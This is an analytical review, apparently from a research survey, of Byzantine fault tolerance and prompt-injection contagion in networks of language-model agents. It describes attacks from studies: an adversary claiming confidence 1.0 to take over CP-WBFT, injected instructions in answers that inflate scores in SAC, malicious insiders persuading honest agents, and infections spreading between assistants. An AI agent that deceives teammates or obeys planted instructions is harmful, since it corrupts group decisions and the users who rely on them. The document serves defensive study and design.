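Checking whether a large graph is r-robust is hard because the definition covers every pair of disjoint groups of agents. Seven agents give 966 pairs, and 20 give about 1.7 billion. Building a robust graph is easier. LeBlanc and colleagues proved that an r-robust graph stays r-robust if each new agent links to at least r existing ones. A designer can start with a full mesh of five agents, which is 3-robust, and link each further agent to any three others already in the graph. A team of 20 built this way has 55 links, compared with 190 in a full mesh, and tolerates one Byzantine agent in every neighbourhood.

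The number of attackers, F, still has to be guessed. *Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) points out that if the estimate is unreliable, agents may discard too much information or let attackers mislead them.

### The claim that six of seven agents can be malicious

Agents that exchange only numbers can run W-MSR in ordinary code, whatever models produced the numbers. But most agents exchange answers in words, which can't be ordered from smallest to largest, so a language-model version of the filter needs another way to decide which reports to ignore.

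*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes CP-WBFT, a method in which agents filter their neighbours' answers by confidence. Each agent gives an answer and a confidence between 0 and 1, then adopts a neighbour's answer if the neighbour's confidence is higher than its own. The group's final answer is the one whose supporters have the highest average confidence, and the number of supporters only breaks ties. In one version, the agents state their confidence when asked. In the other, a classifier trained to recognise correct answers estimates it from each model's internal activations.

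Zheng and colleagues conclude that language-model agents can withstand six malicious agents out of seven, far beyond the classical limit of fewer than a third. Even without CP-WBFT, teams with six malicious agents got 70% to 90% of the arithmetic questions right, depending on topology. They got 10% to 90% right on questions that sound dangerous but are harmless, and did worst in a star with a malicious hub. With the activation classifier, teams got every question right on every topology. With stated confidence, they got 90% to 100% of the arithmetic questions right but only 20% to 40% of the dangerous-sounding ones. Each percentage comes from ten questions, which Zheng and colleagues chose because stronger models tend to get them right and weaker ones wrong.

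The "malicious" agents were weaker models that received the same prompts as the honest agent and tried to answer correctly, without attacking anything. In the first arithmetic test, between 63% and 71% of all the agents' initial answers were right. Even if the honest agent was always right, the six malicious ones must have been right at least 57% of the time.

The spread of the correct answer is easier to see in the results with the activation classifier, which come from questions that all six malicious agents at first got wrong. All seven agents ended up with the correct answer in a mesh, three in a chain, and two in a star with a malicious hub. In each case, these were the honest agent and its direct neighbours. The malicious agents copied the correct answer as soon as they saw it with a higher confidence than their own, which a Byzantine agent could refuse to do.

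### Why accuracy does not refute the classical bound

According to the classical bound, no procedure can guarantee agreement when a third or more of the agents may behave in any way at all. No score on a test against one mild kind of behaviour can contradict this.

The problem that the bound describes also disappears when only one agent is honest, because agreement only requires honest agents to agree with one another. A lone honest agent can meet all three of Khan and colleagues' conditions by ignoring everyone and keeping its own vote. But a procedure that tolerates up to six Byzantine agents must also work when only two or three are Byzantine. If all the honest agents then ignored their neighbours, those that started with different votes would never agree.

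Questions with known answers make filtering even easier. An agent that can solve an arithmetic problem can check what its neighbours tell it, and ultimately doesn't need them. The classical theory assumes that an agent has no such check, which better describes seven agents deciding whether a software package is safe when each has seen different evidence. If a neighbour reports a suspicious connection in a log that only it can read, another agent can't verify the report by solving the problem again. Zheng and colleagues' results are evidence that a capable model can often recognise a wrong answer in a task it can do itself, which is a different claim from saying that a system can tolerate six Byzantine agents.

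### When attackers misreport their confidence

In the version of CP-WBFT that relies on stated confidence, a single agent that always claims certainty can decide the result, because an answer with one supporter at 1.0 beats an answer with six supporters at 0.95.

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, tested this on teams of seven agents. Four used a stronger model, two used a weaker one, and the seventh was an adversary that sent answers a weak model had given to unrelated questions, always with a confidence of 1.0. Under the rule, the other agents had to adopt these answers. In a mesh, the strong agents' accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 81% before they communicated to 50% afterwards, and on commonsense questions it fell from 85% to 17%.

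Lee and colleagues did not attack the version that reads activations. That version would resist a false statement of confidence, but it requires access to the internals of every agent, including the attacker's. This is possible when one organisation runs all the models itself, but not with an outside agent or with commercial models that hide their activations.

### Letting the reader do the scoring

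In Lee and colleagues' method, Self-Anchored Consensus (SAC), each agent judges its neighbours' answers and ignores what those neighbours claim about themselves. The rest of the method follows W-MSR fairly closely.

1. Every agent answers the question. It then scores its own answer from 0 to 1, using a prompt that tells the model to solve the problem again and judge whether the answer is correct.
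2. It sends its answer to its neighbours and scores each of theirs in the same way.
3. Among the neighbours' answers that score below its own, it drops the F lowest, or all of them if there are fewer than F.
4. It rewrites its answer after reading the ones it kept, together with their scores. The prompt tells it to prefer high scores but to keep its own answer if it believes that answer is right.
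5. It scores the new answer and repeats from step 2, for six rounds in the tests.

W-MSR drops the highest and lowest reports, but SAC drops only the lowest, since an answer can't be too correct. With SAC, seven agents make 91 model calls per question over six rounds, compared with seven if each agent simply answered once.

Lee and colleagues require the graph to be (F + 1)-robust. They counted the two weak agents as Byzantine along with the adversary, because weak agents also spread wrong answers, so F was three and the graph had to be 4-robust, the maximum for seven agents. They used a mesh, random graphs that they had checked, and a design from *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness* (2025) that reaches the maximum with as few links as possible. In this design, five agents all link to one another and the other two each link to four of the five, which makes 18 links instead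 of the mesh's 21. Robustness depends on which three links are missing. If no two of them share an agent, the graph is only 3-robust, even though its connectivity is five, compared with four in the 4-robust design.

The table gives results for the mesh. The last two columns show how often a majority of the honest agents, including the weak ones, had the right answer after six rounds.

| Questions | Strong / weak model | Strong agents before communicating | Honest majority, CP-WBFT | Honest majority, SAC |
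|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 competition problems (MATH) | GPT-4o mini / GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81% | 49% | 78% |
| 30 commonsense questions | GPT-5 / GPT-4o | 83% | 17% | 83% |
| MATH-500, all 500 problems | Qwen3-4B / Qwen2.5-1.5B | 68% | 47% | 75% |
| Five full commonsense sets | Qwen3-4B / Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 38% | 56% |
| AIME 2025, harder competition problems | Qwen3-4B-Thinking / Qwen3-4B | 74% | 0% | 77% |
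| HMMT-25, harder competition problems | GPT-5.6 Sol / none, with three adversaries | 100% | 10% | 93% |

The gap between the two methods is far too large to be chance, even with 30 questions. SAC's honest majority scored 80%, 83% and 77% on the small commonsense set, depending on the graph, but these differences could be chance, because with 30 questions each figure has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

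SAC looks less effective when the strong agents are compared with their own starting accuracy. On MATH-500, communication raised the strong agents from 68% to 72% and the weak ones from 42% to 55%. But on HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol answered every question correctly on its own and dropped to 93% after six rounds with three adversaries. SAC mostly keeps strong agents from getting much worse, while weak ones sometimes improve.

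The experiments also don't show that robustness matters, because every graph in them met the (F + 1) condition, including those in a further test with nine agents. How SAC would have done on a chain or a star is unknown. The adversary was easy to spot because it answered a different question, and a plausible wrong solution would be much harder to score. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of attack.

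### Does the guarantee hold when the scorer is faulty?

SAC uses a weaker graph condition than W-MSR, requiring only that the whole graph, including Byzantine agents, be (F + 1)-robust. Lee and colleagues prove a correspondingly weaker result. With F = 3 and seven agents, W-MSR would need the four honest agents to form a 4-robust graph, which is impossible because a graph of four agents can be at most 2-robust.

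Under their Property 4.3, every answer an agent keeps scores at least as high as the lowest score that agent gives to any reliable agent's answer, where "reliable" means neither weak nor adversarial. The property holds if the scoring agent is itself reliable. Suppose such an agent kept an answer that scored below all the reliable ones. That answer scored below the agent's own, so it was eligible for removal. The agent must have dropped F others that scored no higher, which means it had F + 1 Byzantine neighbours, but the model allows only F.

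The proof fails for a faulty agent in two places. First, the F-local model limits the number of Byzantine neighbours only for agents outside the Byzantine set, so a faulty agent may have more than F. Second, an agent drops only answers that score below its own. For example, a weak agent in the mesh of seven might score its own answer 0.1, the adversary's 0.2 and the four reliable agents' answers 0.9 each. It would keep the adversary's answer because 0.2 is not below 0.1, even though every reliable answer scores far higher. Lee and colleagues state Property 4.3 for all agents, but it is false for this one.

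The damage in this case is probably small, because the agent sees the scores when it rewrites its answer and has four good answers to choose from. Overconfidence is worse, and Lee and colleagues name it as a main way SAC fails. If a weak agent scores its own wrong answer 1.0 and correct answers low, it discards the correct ones. One of the two outer agents in the 18-link graph has only four neighbours, and it could drop three reliable ones and keep the adversary. The inequality in Property 4.3 would then hold, but it would be worthless because it only compares the agent's scores, which are wrong, with one another.

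A second result, Property 4.4, has a similar gap. After every agent has dropped up to F neighbours, at least one agent's information can still reach all the others. Lee and colleagues infer that the reliable agents stay connected among themselves, but this doesn't follow, because the remaining routes may start at a Byzantine agent or pass through one. In the mesh of seven, each of the four reliable agents could misjudge the other three, drop them and listen only to the three Byzantine agents. Robustness ensures that an agent still has a neighbour to listen to, but only accurate scoring makes that neighbour likely to be reliable.

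An injected instruction could also enter during scoring, because an agent has to read a neighbour's answer before it can decide to drop it, and that answer could contain an instruction to award full marks. The software limits the harm by extracting a single number from the scoring model's reply, so a dropped answer never reaches the prompt for rewriting. However, an answer that uses a planted instruction to get a high score does reach that prompt. Lee and colleagues' tests don't measure this risk, because their adversary sent wrong answers but no instructions, and their agents had no tools.

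## Why links that help agreement also carry infection

Agreement and filtering procedures treat the Byzantine agents as a fixed group that no agent joins by reading a message. This suits processors, which run the same program whatever their neighbours send. But a language model may change its behaviour because of what it reads, and the argument against dense links is based on this possibility.

1. A team can count on agreement only while at most f of its agents are Byzantine.
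2. The proofs assume that an honest agent stays honest whatever it reads.
3. Infection turns honest agents into Byzantine ones through what they read.
4. The number of Byzantine agents can therefore rise above f while the team is still deciding.
5. Tolerating a larger f takes more separate paths between agents, and infection can travel along every one of them.

The classical Byzantine guarantees still hold when infection spreads between language-model agents, as long as f, the number of Byzantine agents they tolerate, is at least the number infected by the time the team decides. A Byzantine agent may behave normally for a while, so the proofs already cover one that turns bad halfway through. Lee and colleagues likewise count a language-model agent as Byzantine if it sends unreliable information in any round. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026)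 therefore goes too far when it concludes, partly because infection changes the number of compromised agents, that the guarantees don't apply to networks of these agents.

Nobody knows in advance how many agents will be infected. In a mesh of seven agents that tolerates two faulty ones (f = 2), one infected agent can write to all six others, and agreement is no longer guaranteed once two of them are infected too. Tolerating three faulty agents takes a mesh of ten, so the infection can reach three more.

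*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) adds that classical guarantees rely on messages having fixed meanings and agents following a protocol. Systems whose agents exchange free text may not meet either condition.

### Copies of one model fail together

The agreement theorems hold for any f Byzantine agents, whether or not they fail independently, but independence matters when a designer judges whether f is large enough. *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) explicitly assumes independent failures and explains that, for this to hold under attack, each node should run different code on a different operating system, with its own root password and administrator. Seven copies of one language model don't meet this condition because they share the component that an injection attacks.

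Suppose all seven agents read a planted instruction, and each has a 5% chance of obeying it. With f = 2, the system can tolerate at most two failures. If the agents fail independently, the chance that three or more obey is about 0.4%. If the instruction works either on every copy or on none, that chance is 5%.

Real attacks fall somewhere in between, but a public competition suggests that they are far from independent. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition, which collected about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. When the organisers reran a selection of the successful attacks, those that had succeeded against a Claude or GPT model worked again on the same model at least half the time. For Opus 4.5, an attack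 that had worked once was therefore about a hundred times more likely to succeed than an average attempt. Newer models have replaced these, but a low average success rate would still be a poor guide to how one attack would affect seven copies of the same model.

Mixing models gives limited protection because some attacks work on several models. The 44 selected attacks that had succeeded against Opus 4.5 also worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. However, none of the attacks that had succeeded against Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. Mixing models therefore helps most when the attacker has prepared the text for a weak model but it must pass through a strong one.

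Models share ordinary mistakes too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions. These correlations probably exaggerate the overlap, because the error is the forecast minus the outcome. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors.

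Shared mistakes also weaken defences in which agents score one another's answers, such as SAC. Kim and colleagues found that a model judging other models overrates those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too.

### Disjoint paths and minimum cuts

An infection does the most damage if it gets from an entry agent to a privileged agent. It can do so only if the privileged agent is reachable, meaning that a path of directed edges leads to it from the entry agent.

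If no direct link joins the entry agent to the privileged agent, then by Menger's theorem the largest number of vertex-disjoint paths from one to the other equals the smallest number of intermediate agents whose removal breaks every path. The second number can't be smaller than the first, since removing two agents, for example, leaves at least one of three disjoint paths intact. The harder part of the theorem is that removing as many agents as there are disjoint paths is always enough, if one picks the right ones.

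Dolev's relay scheme needs 2f + 1 disjoint paths between two agents to deliver a vote correctly when f agents lie. By Menger's theorem, keeping an infection from spreading between those two agents then requires removing at least 2f + 1 others.

In a star, every path between two workers runs through the orchestrator, so removing the orchestrator separates them. If the six workers are also linked in a ring, two workers on opposite sides have three disjoint paths between them, one through the orchestrator and one each way round the ring. Separating them means removing the orchestrator and one worker on each side. In a seven-agent network with enough links to reach agreement despite two faulty agents (f = 2), separating any unlinked pair means removing all five other agents. In a full mesh, separating two agents also means cutting the direct link between them.

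The theorem applies to one pair of agents at a time and, in a directed graph, to one direction, so a designer can link some parts of the team more densely than others. Agents that neither read outsiders' text nor hold dangerous tools can have many links among themselves, while the entry agent writes to only one of them. If a monitor raises an alarm, that single link is the obvious one to cut. The drawback is that all the entry agent's reports pass through one agent, which can falsify them.

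### Seven agents and one infected page

To see how much the extra paths matter in practice, suppose the entry agent has read an infected page and each link has one chance to pass the infection on, with probability 0.8, independently of the other links.

In a chain with the entry agent at one end and the privileged agent at the other, the infection must cross all six links, which happens with probability 0.8⁶ = 0.26. Between two workers in a star, it must cross only two links, so the probability is 0.8² = 0.64. In a mesh, it can take the direct link or any of five two-link routes, each of which works with probability 0.64. All of these fail with probability 0.2 × 0.36⁵ = 0.0012, so the infection reaches the privileged agent within two hops with probability 0.999.

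| Topology, and where the two agents sit | Byzantine agents tolerated | Agents to remove to separate the two | Probability of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, opposite ends | 0 | 1 | 0.26 |
| Star, two workers | 0 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Ring, three links apart | 0 | 2 | 0.71 |
| Star with workers also in a ring, opposite workers | 1 | 3 | 0.98 |
| Mesh | 2 | Impossible without cutting their link | 0.999 |

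Connecting the star's workers in a ring lets the network tolerate one Byzantine agent, but it cuts the privileged agent's chance of escaping infection from 36% to 2%. The plain ring has more exposure than the star and still tolerates no Byzantine agents. Removing one agent can disconnect either the chain or the star, but their exposure differs because it depends on distance as well as the number of paths.

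More resistant agents lower all these probabilities, but infection remains much more likely to spread in the mesh than in the chain or the star. If each link transmits with probability 0.1, infection reaches the far end of the chain one time in a million and the other worker in the star 1% of the time. In the mesh it reaches the privileged agent 14% of the time, mostly through the direct link.

A value of 0.8 is plausible. In *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), personal assistants with private memories read and wrote files that their users exchanged. Once an infection had taken hold in one assistant, the fitted probability that it spread to another was 0.71 for GPT-5.6 Luna and 0.98 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with two other models in between. However, these figures cover spread to any further assistant, possibly after many exposures, so the chance that one particular link transmits on one occasion could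 be much lower.

### What the example leaves out

Agents usually exchange more than one message. If every link gets two independent tries, each link's probability of transmitting rises to 0.96, and the probability for the whole chain rises from 0.26 to 0.78. With three tries, the chain's probability reaches 0.95. Sparse topologies therefore delay an infection more reliably than they stop it. Stored text makes this worse. In one simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file kept infecting new readers for 41 time steps and caused 22 of the 30 infections.

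Some links also carry much more infection than others. In that experiment's larger simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the 20% that spread the infection most caused 69% of transmissions. The three largest spreaders were each the most widely read assistant in their run.

Rewording helps a chain of agents limit infection, because an agent that summarises what it reads may lose part of a planted instruction, and these losses add up along the chain. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 98% of assistants in the main tests stored the attacker's goal, but only 71% also kept enough of the instruction to spread it. The main version of the attack reduced this loss by using an outside service to restore the original wording, so a long chain protects better when agents can't contact unapproved servers.

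Shared weaknesses can remove the effect of topology. Suppose 80% of attacks work on every copy of a model and the other 20% work on none. Each link still transmits with probability 0.8, but the links all succeed or fail together, so the privileged agent's risk is 0.8 in every topology. That risk is slightly lower than before for the mesh and three times as high for the chain.

The case for sparse graphs depends most on the assumption that one infected neighbour is enough to infect an agent. Suppose instead that an agent accepts a claim only if at least half the agents it reads already hold it. In a chain, one neighbour out of two is enough, so a claim planted at one end spreads to the other. In a star, the hub hears the claim from one worker out of six and ignores it. In a mesh, every honest agent hears it from only one of six colleagues, so it doesn't spread. Under this rule, extra links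 contain the claim. The rule seems more plausible for false claims than for injected instructions, since a model that mistakes text for a command is likely to act on the first copy.

Topology may also change how likely an agent is to comply with a harmful request, because it determines how much of the task each agent sees. Hagag and colleagues gave teams of GPT-4o agents harmful requests from a malicious user, which is a different threat from infection. On browser tasks, teams arranged in a star completed 31% of the requests and those in a mesh completed 7%, apparently because agents in the mesh saw the whole goal and refused it. On coding tasks, the chain completed the most, at 43%, and the star 18%. A model with the same transmission probability for every topology can't represent such differences.

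### Sending votes widely and text narrowly

Agents can reach agreement by exchanging only votes or numbers, but an injected instruction can spread only over links that carry text. A designer could therefore build two graphs over the same agents, one with many paths that carry only a yes or a no, and one with few paths that carry free text. Menger's theorem applies to each graph separately, so two agents could have five disjoint paths for votes and one for text.

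This works against injected instructions if ordinary software checks the format and counts the votes, so that no model reads anything else through the voting links. It doesn't stop false claims, because a false claim can be a single word. In the coordination game of *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), everyone gains if all agents cooperate, and one refusal spoils the result. A single agent that announced cooperation and then refused was enough to end coordination, and the others did not recover after noticing the deception. The game is an extreme case because it requires unanimity, whereas agreement procedures are designed to outvote a lying agent.

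Outvoting works only if most of the voters are still honest, and they may have read the infected text before they vote. The two graphs together must therefore ensure that free text from any one outside source infects at most f voters. Seven agents that each read their own evidence and exchange only votes meet this condition for f = 2, because one poisoned page reaches only one agent. If a single web reader summarises the page for all seven, the condition can fail no matter how many paths the votes have. It can also fail if an attacker plants the same text in three of the seven sources, particularly when all the agents run the same model.

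*Persuasion from Within* (Ju, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that were protected by a filter for numbers but also read messages. Three honest agents and one malicious insider, all linked to one another, each chose a position on a line, and the honest agents tried to meet at one point within ten rounds. They succeeded 46% of the time when there was no insider. The table shows how often they succeeded with an insider present.

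| Insider | No filter | W-MSR |
|---|---|---|
| Names random positions | 30% | 66% |
| Always names an extreme position | 24% | 37% |
| Trained to choose positions; another model writes the messages | 23% | 35% |
| Trained to choose positions and write messages | 14% | 23% |

A mesh of four satisfies the exact condition for W-MSR with one Byzantine agent, yet the honest agents usually failed to meet. The theorem guarantees only approximate agreement, and only for agents that average the values they keep. These agents were language models that chose their own positions, so the result doesn't contradict it. Success under W-MSR was 35% when the insider was trained only to choose positions and 23% when it was also trained to write its messages, which supports keeping text away from voters. But an insider that just named extreme positions did almost as much harm as the one trained only on positions,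 so the honest agents' handling of plain numbers was also a weakness. Letting code compute the averages would address that.

Text did more damage in debates on multiple-choice questions, where agents need one another's arguments. The trained insider lowered the honest agents' accuracy from 69% to 25%, and W-MSR raised it only to 46%. Training the honest agents to keep their original answers under such attacks restored accuracy to 69%. This defence directly addresses the assumption that honest agents stay honest whatever they read, but Ju and colleagues did not retrain the insider to overcome it.

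In the game with positions, the insider did the most harm when it was linked to all the honest agents, and less when it was linked to two. It had no effect when it was at the end of a path, or on the outside of a star whose hub was instructed to be stubborn.

However, much of what agents do can't be reduced to votes. Seven agents can vote on whether to install a software package, but if the package has a fault, one of them has to describe the fault to the agent that writes the repair. That description is free text, and the agent receiving it can run code.

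## Experiments on the spread of false answers

The seven-agent example assumed a fixed chance that an infection crosses each link. Several research groups have measured how far false claims spread. They plant an agent that argues for a wrong answer but gives no commands, then count how many of its teammates adopt that answer. An honest agent counts as infected if it adopts the wrong answer and then defends it to its neighbours.

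### One attacker among six agents

In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared five topologies, each with six GPT-4o mini agents, one of them an attacker. In the first turn, each agent answered a question on its own. In each of the nine later turns, it read its neighbours' latest answers and reasoning and could revise its own answer. The attacker had instructions to present a given wrong answer as its own opinion and to explain why anyone who disagreed was mistaken. The honest agents had instructions to change their answer if they found another agent's reasoning valid. The score was the share of correct answers among the five honest agents after the tenth turn.

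The questions came from three sets: 153 statements of fact to judge true or false, 127 multiple-choice commonsense questions, and 113 mathematics problems. In one exchange, agents in a mesh with two attackers judged the statement that under the first law of thermodynamics energy cannot be created or destroyed. An attacker objected that this leaves out how energy changes form. An honest agent switched its answer from true to false by the fourth turn, and at the tenth it was still presenting the attacker's objection as its own view. A language model wrote the fact set from a prompt that asked only for true statements, so an agent that only became more pedantic would also score worse.

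| Topology | Attacker's place | Honest agents that read the attacker | Facts, no attacker | Facts, one attacker | Facts, two attackers | Commonsense, one attacker | Maths, one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | End | 1 | 93.7% | 84.2% | 81.4% | 65.4% | 83.7% |
| Ring | All places alike | 2 | 91.8% | 78.2% | 71.7% | 61.4% | 83.9% |
| Tree | Top | 2 | 92.6% | 75.0% | 63.4% | 57.5% | 83.0% |
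| Star | Hub | 5 | 92.9% | 66.8% | 57.0% | 53.5% | 84.8% |
| Mesh | All places alike | 5 | 93.5% | 80.4% | 58.5% | 58.3% | 85.8% |

(The second and third columns describe the tests with one attacker.)

The "star" in Yu and colleagues' tests is a hub linked to five outer agents that also form a ring, judging by its reported efficiency score of 0.833. Efficiency is the average of one divided by the distance over all pairs of agents. The ringed star has ten pairs one link apart and five pairs two links apart, which gives (10 + 5/2)/15 = 0.833, while a plain star of six would score (5 + 10/2)/15 = 0.667. This is the design with an orchestrator and a ring of workers that tolerates one Byzantine agent in the classical theory. The reported values of eigenvector centrality, which is high for an agent whose neighbours are themselves well connected, match an attacker at the end of the chain, at the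 top of the tree and at the hub of the ringed star.

### Does high connectivity make things worse?

Yu and colleagues conclude that highly connected topologies are more vulnerable and that the star and the mesh are typically the weakest. Their own results contradict this for the mesh. It came second best on the facts, ahead of the ring and the tree, although it has 15 links and they have six and five. It came third on commonsense questions. It came first on mathematics, but only 2.8 points separate the five topologies there, which is too little to rank them on 113 problems.

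The attacker's centrality predicts the results much better than the overall efficiency of the graph. On both the facts and the commonsense questions, final accuracy falls with each increase in the attacker's centrality, with the ring and the mesh tied on centrality. Five topologies are too few to establish a general rule. But going from the chain to the star changes the shape of the graph and also moves the attacker from the least connected position to the most connected one, so either change could account for the result.

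Comparing the ringed star with the mesh avoids most of this problem, because all five honest agents read the attacker in both. Each also read two honest colleagues in the star and four in the mesh, so the attacker wrote a third of the messages each agent read in the star and a fifth in the mesh. The honest agents' final scores on the facts were 13.6 points higher in the mesh. None of them filtered their neighbours' reports by a rule such as W-MSR, so the extra honest messages seem to have helped simply by outweighing the attacker's.

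Adding a second attacker removed that protection. The mesh's score on the factual questions fell from 80.4% to 58.5% when attackers wrote two fifths of what each honest agent read, while the chain's score fell by less than three points. More links helped while there were few attackers, but the chain was the safest topology on these questions with either one or two attackers.

Yu and colleagues also varied the attacker's position on the commonsense questions, and this had a smaller effect than the centrality scores would suggest. Accuracy fell by 10.6 points between the first and last turns when the attacker was at the hub of the star, and by 7.0 points when it was on the outside. Three agents, including the hub, read an outer agent's messages in this star, so an outer agent isn't very isolated. In the chain, moving the attacker from the end to the second place did no additional harm.

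The choice of model made a larger difference than the topology. When Yu and colleagues repeated the fact test with Claude 3 Haiku, honest agents' final accuracy was 28.6% in the chain, 18.9% in the mesh and 9.4% in the star. Even the chain did far worse than the worst topology with GPT-4o mini.

The content of the claim also mattered, because topology can only limit the spread of a claim that the model might accept. On a set of statements expressing stereotypes, GPT-4o mini agents rejected the attacker's view at least 99.8% of the time in every topology. The other agents also influenced the attacker, whose accuracy on these statements rose from 5% to 23% in the mesh but peaked at 11% in the tree. Llama 3.1 70B was easier to persuade, and its accuracy in the chain fell from 96% to 69%.

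### Teams in which the chain does worst

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) reached nearly the opposite ranking in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They made one agent faulty in each of six existing multi-agent systems. In some runs, they rewrote that agent's standing instructions so that it kept doing its job but added errors that were hard to notice. In others, software intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones. The tasks were writing code, solving trick arithmetic questions, translating sentences and judging which of two texts was better.

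The systems had three kinds of structure. In linear systems, each agent hands its work to the next and gets nothing back. In flat systems, all the agents talk to one another. Hierarchical systems have an agent above the others, such as a judge who hears two debaters. Averaged over GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and over both kinds of fault, linear systems lost 23.7 points out of 100, flat ones 10.5 and hierarchical ones 5.5.

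These averages hide large differences between systems with the same structure. The table gives the share of 164 programming problems that each system solved with GPT-3.5, before and after the software inserted semantic errors into the faulty agent's messages.

| System | Structure | Faulty agent | Agent that gives the final output | No errors | With errors | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
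| MetaGPT | Linear | Code engineer | Test engineer | 50.0% | 26.8% | 23.2 |
| Self-collaboration | Linear | Coder | Tester | 76.2% | 40.9% | 35.3 |
| Camel | Flat | Assistant | User | 62.2% | 29.3% | 32.9 |
| SPP | Flat | Programmer | AI assistant | 65.2% | 34.8% | 30.4 |
| MAD | Hierarchical | Debater | Judge | 62.2% | 53.7% | 8.5 |
| AgentVerse | Hierarchical | Solver | Critic | 72.6% | 49.4% | 23.2 |

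On this test, AgentVerse lost as many points as MetaGPT despite its hierarchy, and the flat systems did no better than the linear ones. MAD stands out because its judge receives answers from two debaters who worked on the same problem, so a correct answer is usually still available when one debater is faulty.

The hierarchical average also includes cases in which faults improved the result. In one exchange between Camel's two agents, the second agent noticed an obvious inserted bug and asked for a correction, and the coder then fixed both that bug and an older one that neither agent had mentioned. MAD, Camel and AgentVerse all did better on some tasks when errors were inserted. An attacker would avoid errors that are likely to prompt a review.

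### Why the two rankings clash

Yu and colleagues ranked the chain first and Huang and colleagues ranked it last, largely because they scored different things. Yu and colleagues averaged the answers of all the honest agents. Four of the five honest agents in their chain have no direct contact with the attacker, so converting the one neighbour barely changes the average. Huang and colleagues scored only the final output. If the coder in a three-agent chain writes faulty code, the tester either catches the fault or delivers it, and the healthy analyst can't help because it works before the coder.

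The experiments also placed their faulty agents differently. Yu and colleagues put their attacker at the end of a two-way chain, where removing it would leave all the other agents connected. Huang and colleagues put their faulty agent on the only path from the start of the line to the result, so removing it would break that path, which makes it a minimum cut of one agent in the terms of Menger's theorem.

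Honest agents in the two studies also had different starting points. Every agent in *NetSafe* answers the question before it hears from anyone, so it has its own answer to fall back on. A tester in a production line starts from the coder's work and isn't asked to write the program itself, though it might be able to.

Telling agents to check one another's work seems to matter more than how they are connected. Huang and colleagues made the coder in Self-collaboration faulty by rewriting its instructions, then told the agents they could challenge one another's work. The success rate rose from 43.3% to 70.7% with the same three agents in the same order. Adding an inspector that reads and corrects every message brought it to 75.0%, recovering 96% of the loss caused by the faulty coder. Ordinary software can also do some of the checking. Self-collaboration runs its code through a compiler, and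 syntax errors lowered its success rate by less than one percentage point.

A judge or leader at the centre helps only while it is honest. Huang and colleagues gave the arithmetic questions to a star of four agents with one leader and to a mesh of four. The star's accuracy fell from 36% to 30% under one kind of fault and to 28% under the other, while the mesh's fell from 28% to 20% and 16%. They credit the leader with stopping errors, which suggests that the faulty agent was one of the workers. In *NetSafe*'s star, the attacker was the hub, so the two results are compatible. The evidence from Huang and colleagues is weak, however, because with 50 questions the star lost three or four correct answers and the mesh four or six.

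Their tests of faulty managers support the same conclusion. AgentVerse solved 16% of the arithmetic questions when only its solver had faulty instructions, 14% when the solver and critic both did, and 2% when the solver and planner both did. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a survey, describes the same trade-off in debates that end with a judge. The final decisions are more consistent, but the judge becomes a single point of failure.

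Neither ranking directly measures how often a user would receive a wrong answer from a *NetSafe* team. If the user takes a majority vote of five honest agents that are right 67% of the time on average, the vote will be right more often than that if their errors fall on different questions, but not if all five are misled on the same ones. Both studies used models that are now old, so their percentages are a poor guide to current systems.

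### Changing density without moving the attacker

Rings and meshes allow a cleaner test of density because every position in them is equivalent. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) ran such a test in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, using six copies of a newer model, grok-4.3. They linked each agent to two, four or all five of the others and planted one false claim per task. The 36 tasks were fictional, so the agents could not draw on facts learned in training.

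The agent that started with the claim convinced an average of 0.67 neighbours in the ring, 1.33 when each agent had four links, and 1.67 in the mesh. This was a third of the neighbours who received the claim in each case, so more links produced more converts only because more agents heard it. On 12 tasks, the experiment continued until the claim stopped spreading. By then it had convinced 20% of the other agents in the ring and 33% in both denser graphs.

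These results do not show the protection that the mesh seemed to give against one attacker in *NetSafe*. However, a share of exactly one third at all three densities could arise if copies of one model react alike, so that the claim convinces every agent that hears it on a third of the tasks and no agent on the rest. The experiment is also small, with one model and six agents.

Niu and colleagues use a formula to work out when a team can have enough links for accuracy without letting a false claim multiply. Suppose every agent has k neighbours. Let τ be the amount of exposure that an agent sends along each link while it holds the claim, and q the chance that an exposed agent adopts it. The average number of new converts per convert, early in the spread, is

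R = q × τ × k

The claim tends to die out if R is below one. The required accuracy sets a minimum for k, the number of neighbours. In their example, each agent takes a majority vote over its own opinion and its neighbours', and every opinion has an independent 65% chance of being right. For the vote to be right 90% of the time, each agent needs at least 16 neighbours. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, R is 0.64 at 16 neighbours and reaches one at 25, so anything from 16 to 24 neighbours satisfies both requirements. If q is 2/3, R is already 1.28 at 16 neighbours, so no number of neighbours satisfies both.

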